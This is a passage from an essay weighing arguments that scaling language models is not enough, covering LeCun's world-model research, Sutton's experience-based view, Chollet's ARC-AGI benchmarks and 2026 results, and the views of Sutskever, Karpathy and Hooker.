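Two studies from 2026 found that the collapse still occurred, but at a different level of difficulty. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) includes results for GPT-5 on logic puzzles at four levels of difficulty. In one set of ten puzzles, GPT-5 solved none of the five examples at the hardest level on nine puzzles, though on four of those nine it solved all five at the level below. On five of the ten, it also wrote at least a third less text at the hardest level than at the level below, much as the Apple team had observed. These scores are rough because each level had only five examples. GPT-5 also solved none of the easy examples of one puzzle but all of the normal ones, which suggests a problem with the format.

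Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the problems overall and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, and both solved River Crossing at levels where the older models failed. The gains were uneven, though. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems through the sixth level of difficulty but failed Tower of Hanoi at the fourth, where the cheaper DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. The levels are not strictly comparable between puzzles, but if models had acquired a general skill at following rules, it would be odd for the strongest one overall to do worse than a weaker one on a puzzle with such simple rules. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026, so they cannot show where the thresholds are now.

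## The view that intelligence must be learned from the world

Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton both think that a machine has to learn from the world, not just from what people have written about it. LeCun wants it to learn mainly by watching, and Sutton by acting and seeing what happens. Neither objects to neural networks. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for deep learning, and Sutton shared the 2024 award with Andrew Barto for reinforcement learning.

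The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes LeCun as granting that language models are "becoming really good at generating code", though he doesn't believe this will lead to human-level intelligence. Since leaving Meta in November 2025, he has pursued an alternative at his own company, AMI Labs (short for Advanced Machine Intelligence).

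### Errors that compound

In talks in 2023, LeCun presented his best-known argument, that a language model's answers are less likely to be right the longer they are. The model writes an answer one token at a time, and he assumed that each token has a probability e of introducing an error from which the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is then (1 − e)ⁿ, by the same calculation as for the moves in Tower of Hanoi. If e is 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

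The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are permanent. A model that writes "that can't be right" and goes back has repaired one. The table starts from the same 1% error rate and varies the share of errors that the system catches and repairs:

| Errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
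| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing errors doesn't eliminate the decline, since any fixed rate of unrepaired errors ruins a long enough task. But Sinha and colleagues calculated that each tenfold cut in that rate allows tasks ten times as long, and the formula sets no limit on how long they can get.

The argument also assumes that errors are independent, but real errors cluster because some problems are harder than others. Suppose a model never errs on half its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, for an average error rate of 1%. It would complete half of all 1,000-step tasks. If each step instead had an independent 1% chance of error, it would complete only 0.004% of them.

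Sinha and colleagues' experiment and the million-move Tower of Hanoi both showed that repair can work, but something has to notice the error. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by a Google executive, LeCun says that a system can run and check its output if it is a program or a proof, but that more often a person has to judge it. His argument is therefore strongest for long tasks in which nothing reveals a mistake until much later. He also says that systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs". That protects his argument by narrowing it to models that write a single answer straight through, which is not how companies now run their models on hard problems.

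### Four years of looking

LeCun's second argument is that text contains too little information. In 2024 he compared the training data of a large language model with what a four-year-old has seen. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about two million nerve fibers connect the eyes to the brain. He later revised his assumptions on both sides:

| | Child's vision | Model's text |
|---|---|---|
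| 2024 estimate | 10 bytes per fiber per second: about 10¹⁵ bytes | 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes: 2 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Later estimate | 1 byte per fiber per second: about 10¹⁴ bytes | 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes: 9 × 10¹³ bytes |

The first estimate gave the child about 50 times as much data as the model, and the second gave the child only slightly more than the model. LeCun's conclusion has hardly changed. In July 2026 he still maintained that a small child learns more about the world by looking around than a language model learns from everything written on the internet, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina's (2026) report from a conference in Paris.

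One objection to counting bytes is that they don't measure what a learner can use. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives millions of bytes and learns almost nothing, while a page of a physics textbook summarizes centuries of experiments in a few thousand. LeCun has replied that redundancy is useful, because a system can only learn structure from data in which one part helps to predict another. That is true, but it makes the byte count even less informative, because two streams of the same size can have very different amounts of structure.

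Children born blind are another difficulty for this view, since they grow up to reason as well as anyone else without visual data. They still touch things, move around and hear, so their case counts against the importance of vision more than that of contact with the world.

LeCun's own research suggests that the volume of data isn't the main obstacle either. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project he worked on, trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The result was nothing like a four-year-old, though the video was low-resolution and the model could not touch anything in it. If a child learns more from fewer hours, the difference must come from what evolution supplied, from acting as well as watching, or from a better way of learning.

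### Predicting in the abstract

LeCun's third and most technical argument is about that way of learning. He had tried for at least ten years to teach networks about the world by having them predict video, and he told Manyika he was surprised that the idea worked so well for text instead. He explains that a language model can handle uncertainty about the next word by assigning a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame, because there are far too many, and they differ mostly in details that no one could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree.

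Scientists deal with this by ignoring most of the detail. The gas law PV = nRT predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, amount and temperature, without using the position or speed of each molecule. LeCun wants a machine to discover such simplified descriptions for itself and make its predictions within them.

His design for this, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input. The version that Assran and colleagues built learns from video like this:

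1. The software divides a clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible patches into embeddings.
3. A second copy of the encoder processes the whole clip. Its embeddings of the hidden patches are the targets.
4. A predictor network receives the visible patches' embeddings and the positions of the hidden ones, and estimates the missing embeddings.
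5. The loss is the total absolute difference between estimates and targets. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

The loss is ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁, where x is the clip with patches hidden, y is the whole clip, Δ is the positions of the hidden patches, P is the predictor, E is the encoder and Ē is its second copy. The model never produces pixels, so if the motion of the leaves is unpredictable, the encoder can lower the loss by leaving that motion out of the embedding.

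But the encoder can also lower the loss by leaving everything out. If it returns the same numbers for every clip, the predictor only has to repeat them, and the loss falls to zero although the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Language models don't have this problem because their target, the next word in a text, is fixed.

V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by changing its second encoder only slowly. That encoder's parameters are a running average of the first encoder's, and training doesn't adjust them directly. This works in practice, but *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), another paper LeCun co-wrote, points out that the theory behind it is limited.

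Maes and colleagues use a simpler method, which adds a second term to the loss to penalize embeddings that don't collectively form a bell curve in every direction. Identical embeddings have no spread, so a collapsed encoder incurs a heavy penalty. Checking the distribution directly is hard in 192 dimensions, so the method projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random lines and tests whether they form a bell curve on each. Developers have one setting to adjust, compared with six in the closest earlier method. The model has only 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics chip.

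It did worse than older methods on the easiest test, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that such a simple world has too little variety to match a bell curve in so many dimensions.

### What the robots could do

A model that fills in missing video can't yet predict the effects of its own actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's movements. Given the current view and a possible movement, this predictor estimates the embedding of the next view. A person supplies a picture of the goal. The system then tests many movements in the predictor, makes the one whose predicted embedding is closest to that of the goal picture, and repeats the process from the new view.

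They tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The comparison is with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
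| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Oddly, the arm succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at only grasping it. There were only twenty trials, and for the longer task people also supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, which may have helped.

A second comparison, between V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos, bears directly on LeCun's third argument. Cosmos is a video-generating model trained on 20 million hours of footage. In one laboratory, it never managed to pick up and place a cup or a box, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, even though it considered ten times as many options. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the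 effect of predicting embeddings, but the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites other work that also favors that approach.

The tasks were short, and people did part of the planning by choosing the intermediate pictures. The system looked only one movement ahead, of at most about 13 centimeters. Assran and colleagues explain that predictions become less accurate the further ahead the model runs, because each builds on the last. So the compounding errors LeCun describes also affect his own architecture. Both V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel correct for these errors by observing the world again and making a new plan, V-JEPA 2 after every movement and LeWorldModel after a set number of them.

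### What AMI Labs has published

AMI Labs says it aims to build systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had no product or research result in its own name when it launched. Its first substantial group of papers came in October 2026, and several are about looking further ahead.

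*H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several JEPAs. The lowest predicts the next moment in detail. Each higher one predicts further ahead in less detail and passes intermediate goals to the one below. According to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026), a newsletter that follows AMI, all five authors gave the company as their affiliation. The newsletter also reports that using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze.

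More levels don't always help, though. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) includes results for such stacks with two, three and four levels. With a standard planner, success in AntMaze rose from 45% to 59% and then 62%. In Push-T, where the machine must push a T-shaped block into an exact position, success fell from 41% to 15% and then to almost zero. A better planner improved most of these scores but did not change the pattern. This is probably because crossing a maze depends on the general route, while placing a block depends on details that higher levels discard.

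In *LeWAM*, Balestriero (2026) trained the world model together with a component that proposes actions, so the planner no longer starts from random guesses. The success rate was 90% on tasks that involve touching objects, up from 29% for earlier JEPAs, and 46% on long tasks, up from 11%. Randall Balestriero is a professor at Brown University whom French Tech Journal identifies as an AMI researcher.

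*RoboJEPA* (2026), which French Tech Journal also treats as AMI's work, is the most surprising of these papers given LeCun's reputation. It establishes scaling laws for robot world models and trains a predictor with 8 billion parameters, the largest for any JEPA. LeCun evidently doesn't object to scaling itself but thinks companies are scaling the wrong thing.

In November LeCun, Balestriero and Kerda Varaku published *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), which uses the example of a boat that heads north while an unseen current pushes it off course. They prove that a model trained only on what happened cannot determine by itself where the boat would have ended up if it had headed east in the same current, however large the model or its training data. A current that helps northbound boats might also help eastbound ones, or it might hinder them. Both possibilities can produce exactly the same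 records, because no boat travels in both directions at once.

Their solution adds an assumption about physics, which is that over a short time the current pushes the boat by nearly the same amount whichever way it heads. Then

estimated outcome = observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken.

Suppose the model predicts that a boat will move 10 meters north if it heads north and 10 meters east if it heads east. The boat heads north and ends up 10 meters north and 3 meters east. Adding that 3-meter drift to the prediction for heading east gives 13 meters east. In four simulators, this correction raised the share of variation the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%, with no further training. It fails when objects collide or when the hidden influence depends on the action, as with a worn motor that delivers only part of the power requested. The proof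 applies to JEPAs as much as to any other model, and the correction came from an assumption that people supplied.

Other builders of world models reject LeCun's view that a system should not generate pictures. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes, and the company expects it to keep improving with more computing power. PAN 2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, predicts changes in an internal representation and then turns them back into video, so that people can compare the prediction with what really happens (WAM, *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events*, 2026). JEPA has no such check built in, although researchers can train a separate network to draw what an embedding contains. When Maes and colleagues did this, the pictures showed the overall scene but not always the angle of the robot's hand.

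Language models have also started to control robots. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test from November 2026 in which nine leading models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid. All nine earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could play a toy piano. But none put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. This is roughly the weakness LeCun would expect, though the control software may account for some of it. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from five attempts in ten to all ten, with no change to the model.

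So far JEPAs have given good results on short physical tasks, mostly in simulators. These results are evidence that predicting embeddings is a useful way to control a robot, but much weaker evidence that language models cannot reach human-level ability, because no JEPA has yet come close to it either. Michael Rabbat, a co-founder of AMI, said in September that the company was still researching and building, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, and he gave no plans for a product.

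### Sutton's objection

Sutton thinks that intelligence consists of learning to achieve goals, and that an agent does this by trying things and observing the results throughout its life. A better model of video would not satisfy him, because a model like V-JEPA 2 learns from other people's footage, has no reward to pursue, and stops learning before anyone uses it.

Sutton applied this to language models in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He said that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen. Its predictions of the next word are tested only against what somebody wrote, so reading about a locked door teaches it how people write about doors, while an agent that expects the door to open and finds it locked learns something about the door itself. Sutton doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal in his sense, because the prediction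 changes nothing in the world, and without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to do.

Sutton also objects that the models do not learn continually. After training, a company fixes the parameters, and they stay the same through millions of conversations. He thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. For example, a new employee has to learn the habits of a particular office, which no training set contains.

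In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, had proposed a way to do better. They describe agents that live in one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, act through more than text, and learn from rewards that come from the environment. They contrast these rewards with human ratings. If a person judges a cake recipe by reading it, the system learns to write recipes that look good. If someone bakes and eats the cake, the system can learn to write recipes that taste good, including ones an expert would have rejected on paper.

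Silver and Sutton argue that human data in fields such as mathematics and programming is approaching its limit, and that a system that imitates people cannot discover what no person yet knows. Their main example of a system that goes beyond human data is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated 100 million more by attempting proofs and having a program check them.

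### Is a language model an example of the Bitter Lesson?

Sutton's opposition surprised many people in the industry, who treat his 2019 essay, The Bitter Lesson, as the founding text of scaling. Language models use a general method and enormous amounts of computation, as he recommended. Sutton told Patel that he saw the resemblance, but that these models are also a way of building in a great deal of human knowledge. He thinks that language models, which contain what everybody wrote down, will run into the same trouble as older programs that contained rules written by experts.

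Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a developer with 100 times the computing power needs ten times as much text. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, but the amount people write doesn't grow to match. An agent that learns from its own experience can produce more data whenever it has more computing power, at least in a simulator. Sutton therefore expects such agents to overtake language models eventually, as learning and search overtook hand-written knowledge in chess, Go and speech recognition.

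Go fits this view well. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself and beat that version by 100 games to none. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, millions of times a day. No one can simulate a hospital or a marriage that way, and having more chips doesn't speed up real experience of either.

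### Replies from defenders of language models

Patel, who challenged Sutton during the interview and later wrote a response, thinks that imitation and experience work together. AlphaGo started from human games and still became better than any person. Reinforcement learning also needs a starting point, because a system that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. A program that chose 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have about one chance in 10⁹⁴ of producing any particular 20-token answer. Pretraining makes success common enough for trial and error to begin. Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out and may not power the future but are needed to build what comes next.

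Sutton thinks starting from human knowledge does harm. He told Patel that researchers can in principle add learning from experience later, but in practice they become attached to the human knowledge and never fully switch. The companies' growing use of reinforcement learning since 2024 counts against this claim about researchers' habits.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the complaint about goals. When a developer rewards a model for code that passes its tests, the model is no longer learning only what a person would write, since code that any programmer would have thought correct can still fail the tests. When Patel raised such results in mathematics, Sutton granted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He answered that mathematics involves working out consequences from given assumptions, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. This concedes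 a good deal, because his objection then applies only where a machine cannot easily check the result. Half of Amodei's own remaining doubt concerns similar tasks.

They also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said that infants mostly try things out and that nothing in nature resembles training on correct answers. Patel replied that people learn most of what sets them apart from other animals by copying their elders. No one, he said, could work out alone in a lifetime how to hunt seals in the Arctic. Sutton regarded imitation as a small addition to trial and error. Both could be right about children, but machines need not learn the way children do.

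Defenders have only a partial answer to the complaint about continual learning. A model can use whatever is in its input, and a harness can save notes from one session to the next. In the humanoid test, each language model had five practice runs per task to work out a strategy and write itself instructions, so it learned from experience without any change to its parameters. But notes can hold only what a model can put into words, a limit similar to the one Dreyfus saw in hand-written rules. The models that wrote themselves instructions for loading a dishwasher still could not pick up the plates.

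## The view that scaling works but needs new ideas

Some critics of the claim that scaling is sufficient do not object to large neural networks and accept that scale improves them. But they think researchers still need new ideas before a machine can learn as well as a person, or that looking for new ideas is now a better use of resources than building larger models. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, has held such a view since before GPT-3, and he built a test to accompany it.

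### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough data or by building in knowledge. A program that beats everyone at chess may be unable to learn checkers. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure is

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalization) / (prior knowledge + experience)

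The difficulty of generalization is how much a task differs from anything the system has met before. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and become equally skilled at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. The first is far more intelligent by this measure.

The formula shows why Chollet expected little from larger pretraining runs. More text makes a model more skilled, but it also increases the experience in the denominator and leaves fewer tasks that are new to the model. But the definition cannot settle whether scaling will produce human-level ability. A company that wants its accounts done may not care how many examples the system needed to learn accounting.

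Chollet released a test with the paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a change, and then a final grid that the solver has to change by the same rule. In a made-up example, the first pair has gray shapes of two, three and five cells, and the five-cell shape turns red. The second pair has shapes of one and four cells, and the four-cell shape turns red. The final grid has shapes of three, six and two cells. Most people would infer that the largest shape turns red and paint the six-cell shape. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry, and each has its own rule, so memorizing old puzzles should not help.

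### From zero to 87.5%

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that 913 teams entered the first contest on these puzzles, in 2020. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 solved none, and four years later GPT-4o solved about 5%. The much larger GPT-4.5 reached only about 10%, while people consistently scored above 95%, according to The Decoder. Chollet told Patel in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by "five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* connects this remark to the money that language models drew away from other approaches.

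That same month Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, solved about half of a public set of the puzzles with GPT-4o. He had the model write around 8,000 short programs per puzzle and looked for ones that turned each "before" into its "after". This took a lot of computation, but it was also close to the approach Chollet recommends, in which a neural network guides a search through possible programs.

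In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop had set up that year, estimated that the lower score cost about $20 per puzzle, which implied over $3,000 per puzzle for the higher one. It later raised these estimates roughly tenfold. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, but the hidden test puzzles had different rules.

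Chollet accepted the result. He wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not, and by mid-2025 he had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. But he did not attribute o3's success to scaling pretraining. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, models without reasoning at answer time still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026. So his narrow claim about pretraining held up on this test, but he had not expected a language model trained to reason to do so well so soon.

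### Training for the test

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, used the same kind of grids but with rules that interact or apply in sequence. A typical puzzle took people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the old ones. The version of o3 that OpenAI sold to the public scored about 3%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best contest entry, from a team at the chip maker NVIDIA, reached 24% with a model of only 4 billion parameters, at 20 cents per puzzle. By December the best systems scored 40–50%.

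Chollet thought this improvement came partly from the leading companies' spending on targeted training. The forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* reproduces part of a Fast Company article in which he estimates that OpenAI spent "tens of millions" training models specifically for ARC-AGI-2, and calls the practice "preemptive brute forcing". A company can have a model invent new puzzles, try to solve them, check its answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle probably resembles something in the training data, so solving it takes much less adaptation.

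The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives good evidence that ARC data was in the training set of Google's Gemini 3. ARC files represent colors as numbers, and when the foundation tested the model, it wrote about "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", matching the colors correctly even though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any color code. This is only weak evidence that Google trained for the test on purpose, since the puzzles had been public for years, and the paper allows that the training may have been incidental.

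### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The score depends on how many moves the player makes compared with people, so trying moves at random scores poorly.

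The foundation found that people could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put those two models at 0.43% and 0.18%. Chollet had said at the launch that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The rise came that summer. These scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*:

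| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 17 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The results for GPT-5.6 and the DeepSeek model support Chollet's suspicion. Both did well on the second test and poorly on the third, so whatever they had learned from grid puzzles did not carry over to games.

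But the harness also greatly affects these numbers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model. It scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which carries over from one request to the next only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% in a harness that also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. According to the online commenter intenex, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 would get about 30% in the better harness.

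Astra scored 96.7% in the harness that kept its reasoning between moves, even with its reasoning setting at "none", so keeping earlier reasoning mattered more than reasoning for longer. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but the other seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because people do not forget their reasoning between moves.

Other harnesses had already done something similar for weaker models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that solved all the public demonstration games in July, though these are easier to prepare for than the hidden ones. Tycho had a model write each game's rules as a working program and test the program against what happened, a method much like the one Chollet recommends. Astra also invented a shorthand for each game, writing "retract10 to2", for example, to plan the movement of one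 mechanism. These are explicit symbols of the kind Marcus wants, though a neural network produced them.

Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, but on these games they no longer are if one counts only moves. Chollet's 2019 formula also counts what a player knew beforehand, which for Astra includes an enormous amount of training, perhaps with similar games. The foundation measured efficiency by moves alone because that allows a direct comparison with people, but this leaves out much of the experience that the original definition was meant to penalize.

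### A lasting gap or a moving target

In posts that commenters copied, Chollet recalled predicting that a frontier model would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how directly companies aimed at it. It took six months, and he wrote that the speed of progress would surprise a lot of people. Knoop still said there was no evidence for calling Astra AGI. The foundation had announced in advance that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it noted that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation.

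When o3 appeared in 2024, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. A new version of ARC applies that fixed criterion again, although some readers see it as moving the goalposts, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper itself calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". Each version also exposed a real weakness, since models that scored below 1% in March plainly could not do something that people could.

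A low score at launch is poor evidence of how much weakness remains, however, because the designers look for tasks that current models fail. The time it takes a system to pass 85% is better evidence. That took five years on ARC-AGI-1, less than 15 months on ARC-AGI-2 and just over five months on ARC-AGI-3. Companies now deliberately target these tests, which explains some of the acceleration, but a gap that closes this quickly is hard to call a barrier. Chollet's position would be much stronger if a fourth version lasted for years.

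### What Sutskever thinks scaling will still do

Ilya Sutskever's doubts attracted attention because he had been among the first to argue for scale. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power was still growing but data was not, because there is only one internet, and he called its text the fossil fuel of AI. A month earlier he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling and that the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery". *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes this remark but argues that it was premature to declare model scaling dead. The loss curves that OpenAI published in November 2026 bear out that caution, though Sutskever had not ruled out a different way of pretraining.

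Sutskever explained his view at length in a November 2025 interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He now dated the age of scaling to 2020–2025 and called the period from 2012 to 2020 an age of research, so the labels are loose. He said companies had taken their direction from the word "scaling", because buying more chips and data for a recipe known to work is a low-risk investment, while paying people to look for a new recipe may produce nothing. As a result, he said, there were "more companies than ideas", and they all did the same thing.

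In the interview, he raised the question of whether 100 times more scale would make everything different. He answered that it would be different "for sure" but that it would not transform everything. People often quote the interview as if he had said that scaling was finished. He did say that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", but he still expected them to keep improving and thought companies could earn "stupendous revenue" from them. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, but did not think current methods would lead to it.

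Sutskever's main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practices for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models resemble the first, only more so. He suspected that companies unintentionally make this worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on. That could explain why a model may excel on a hard test but introduce a second bug when asked to fix the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

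Amodei answers the data problem by arguing that evolution has already done much of a person's learning. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But he notes that people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning than models do. The argument has some force, but evolution could have supplied more general abilities that people use in mathematics, such as planning and language.

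Sutskever suggested that part of that better way may be a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is in. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anything grades its answer, and it learns nothing until then. But he said a value function would only save time, because anything it makes possible is also possible without it, "just more slowly". He regarded poor generalization as the deeper problem. He told Patel he had many opinions about how to solve it, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail.

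Patel asked how Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, could tell a good idea from a bad one without as much computing power as its rivals. Researchers had adopted the transformer, the network design behind language models, only after it kept working at larger scales. Sutskever accepted that history but pointed out that the original experiments had used no more than 64 graphics chips, and that his company could spend most of its $3 billion on research because it had no customers to serve. Patel noted that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever conceded that building the best system takes more computing power, but he thought that showing an idea works does not.

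### Karpathy and the missing parts of an agent

Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on computer vision for self-driving. In October 2025 he told Patel that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could not yet do the work of an employee or an intern. He said they were not intelligent enough, were poor at using a computer, and didn't remember what people told them. He thought these problems could be fixed, but that it would take about a decade.

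Andrej Karpathy had just written nanochat, a compact codebase for training a small chatbot, and coding agents had been little help. They kept treating his code like typical code on the internet and tried to add standard parts he had left out on purpose. He also criticized reinforcement learning for crediting every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns, and compared it to sucking supervision through a straw. His years at Tesla had made him wary of good demonstrations, because going from 90% reliability to 99% had taken about as much work as reaching 90%, and so had each further step, such as from 99% to 99.9%.

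Karpathy changed his mind about programming within months. In January 2026 he wrote that he had done about 80% of his coding himself in November but was leaving about 80% of it to agents by December. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Neither post was about continual learning, and code is unusually easy to check by machine. Still, a large part of what he had expected to take a decade happened in his own job in about two months.

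### Hooker on small models and large ones

Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, questions whether companies get good value from making models larger. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) treated "is bigger always better?" as a decades-old question in computer science, and she argues in a later paper, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, that it is not. According to Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not performance on the tasks people care about. Her best-known evidence is that small models have overtaken much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, made by a laboratory Hooker led, beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Dubach adds that she found this trend to be systematic in two years of submissions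 to a public leaderboard.

Parameters are only part of scale, though. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives a rough estimate of the computing power behind three of these models:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 2 | 4 × 10²³ |
| Falcon | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
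| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7 × 10²³ |

BLOOM was trained on a tenth of the text that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends, so it was an easy model to beat. Falcon is a better example for Hooker, because its developers followed the rule almost exactly. Llama-3 8B had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, and was trained on more than four times as much data with about a fifth of the compute. So better data and methods in the seven months between the two releases were worth at least a fivefold increase in compute, which is a substantial gain but much smaller than the difference in parameters suggests.

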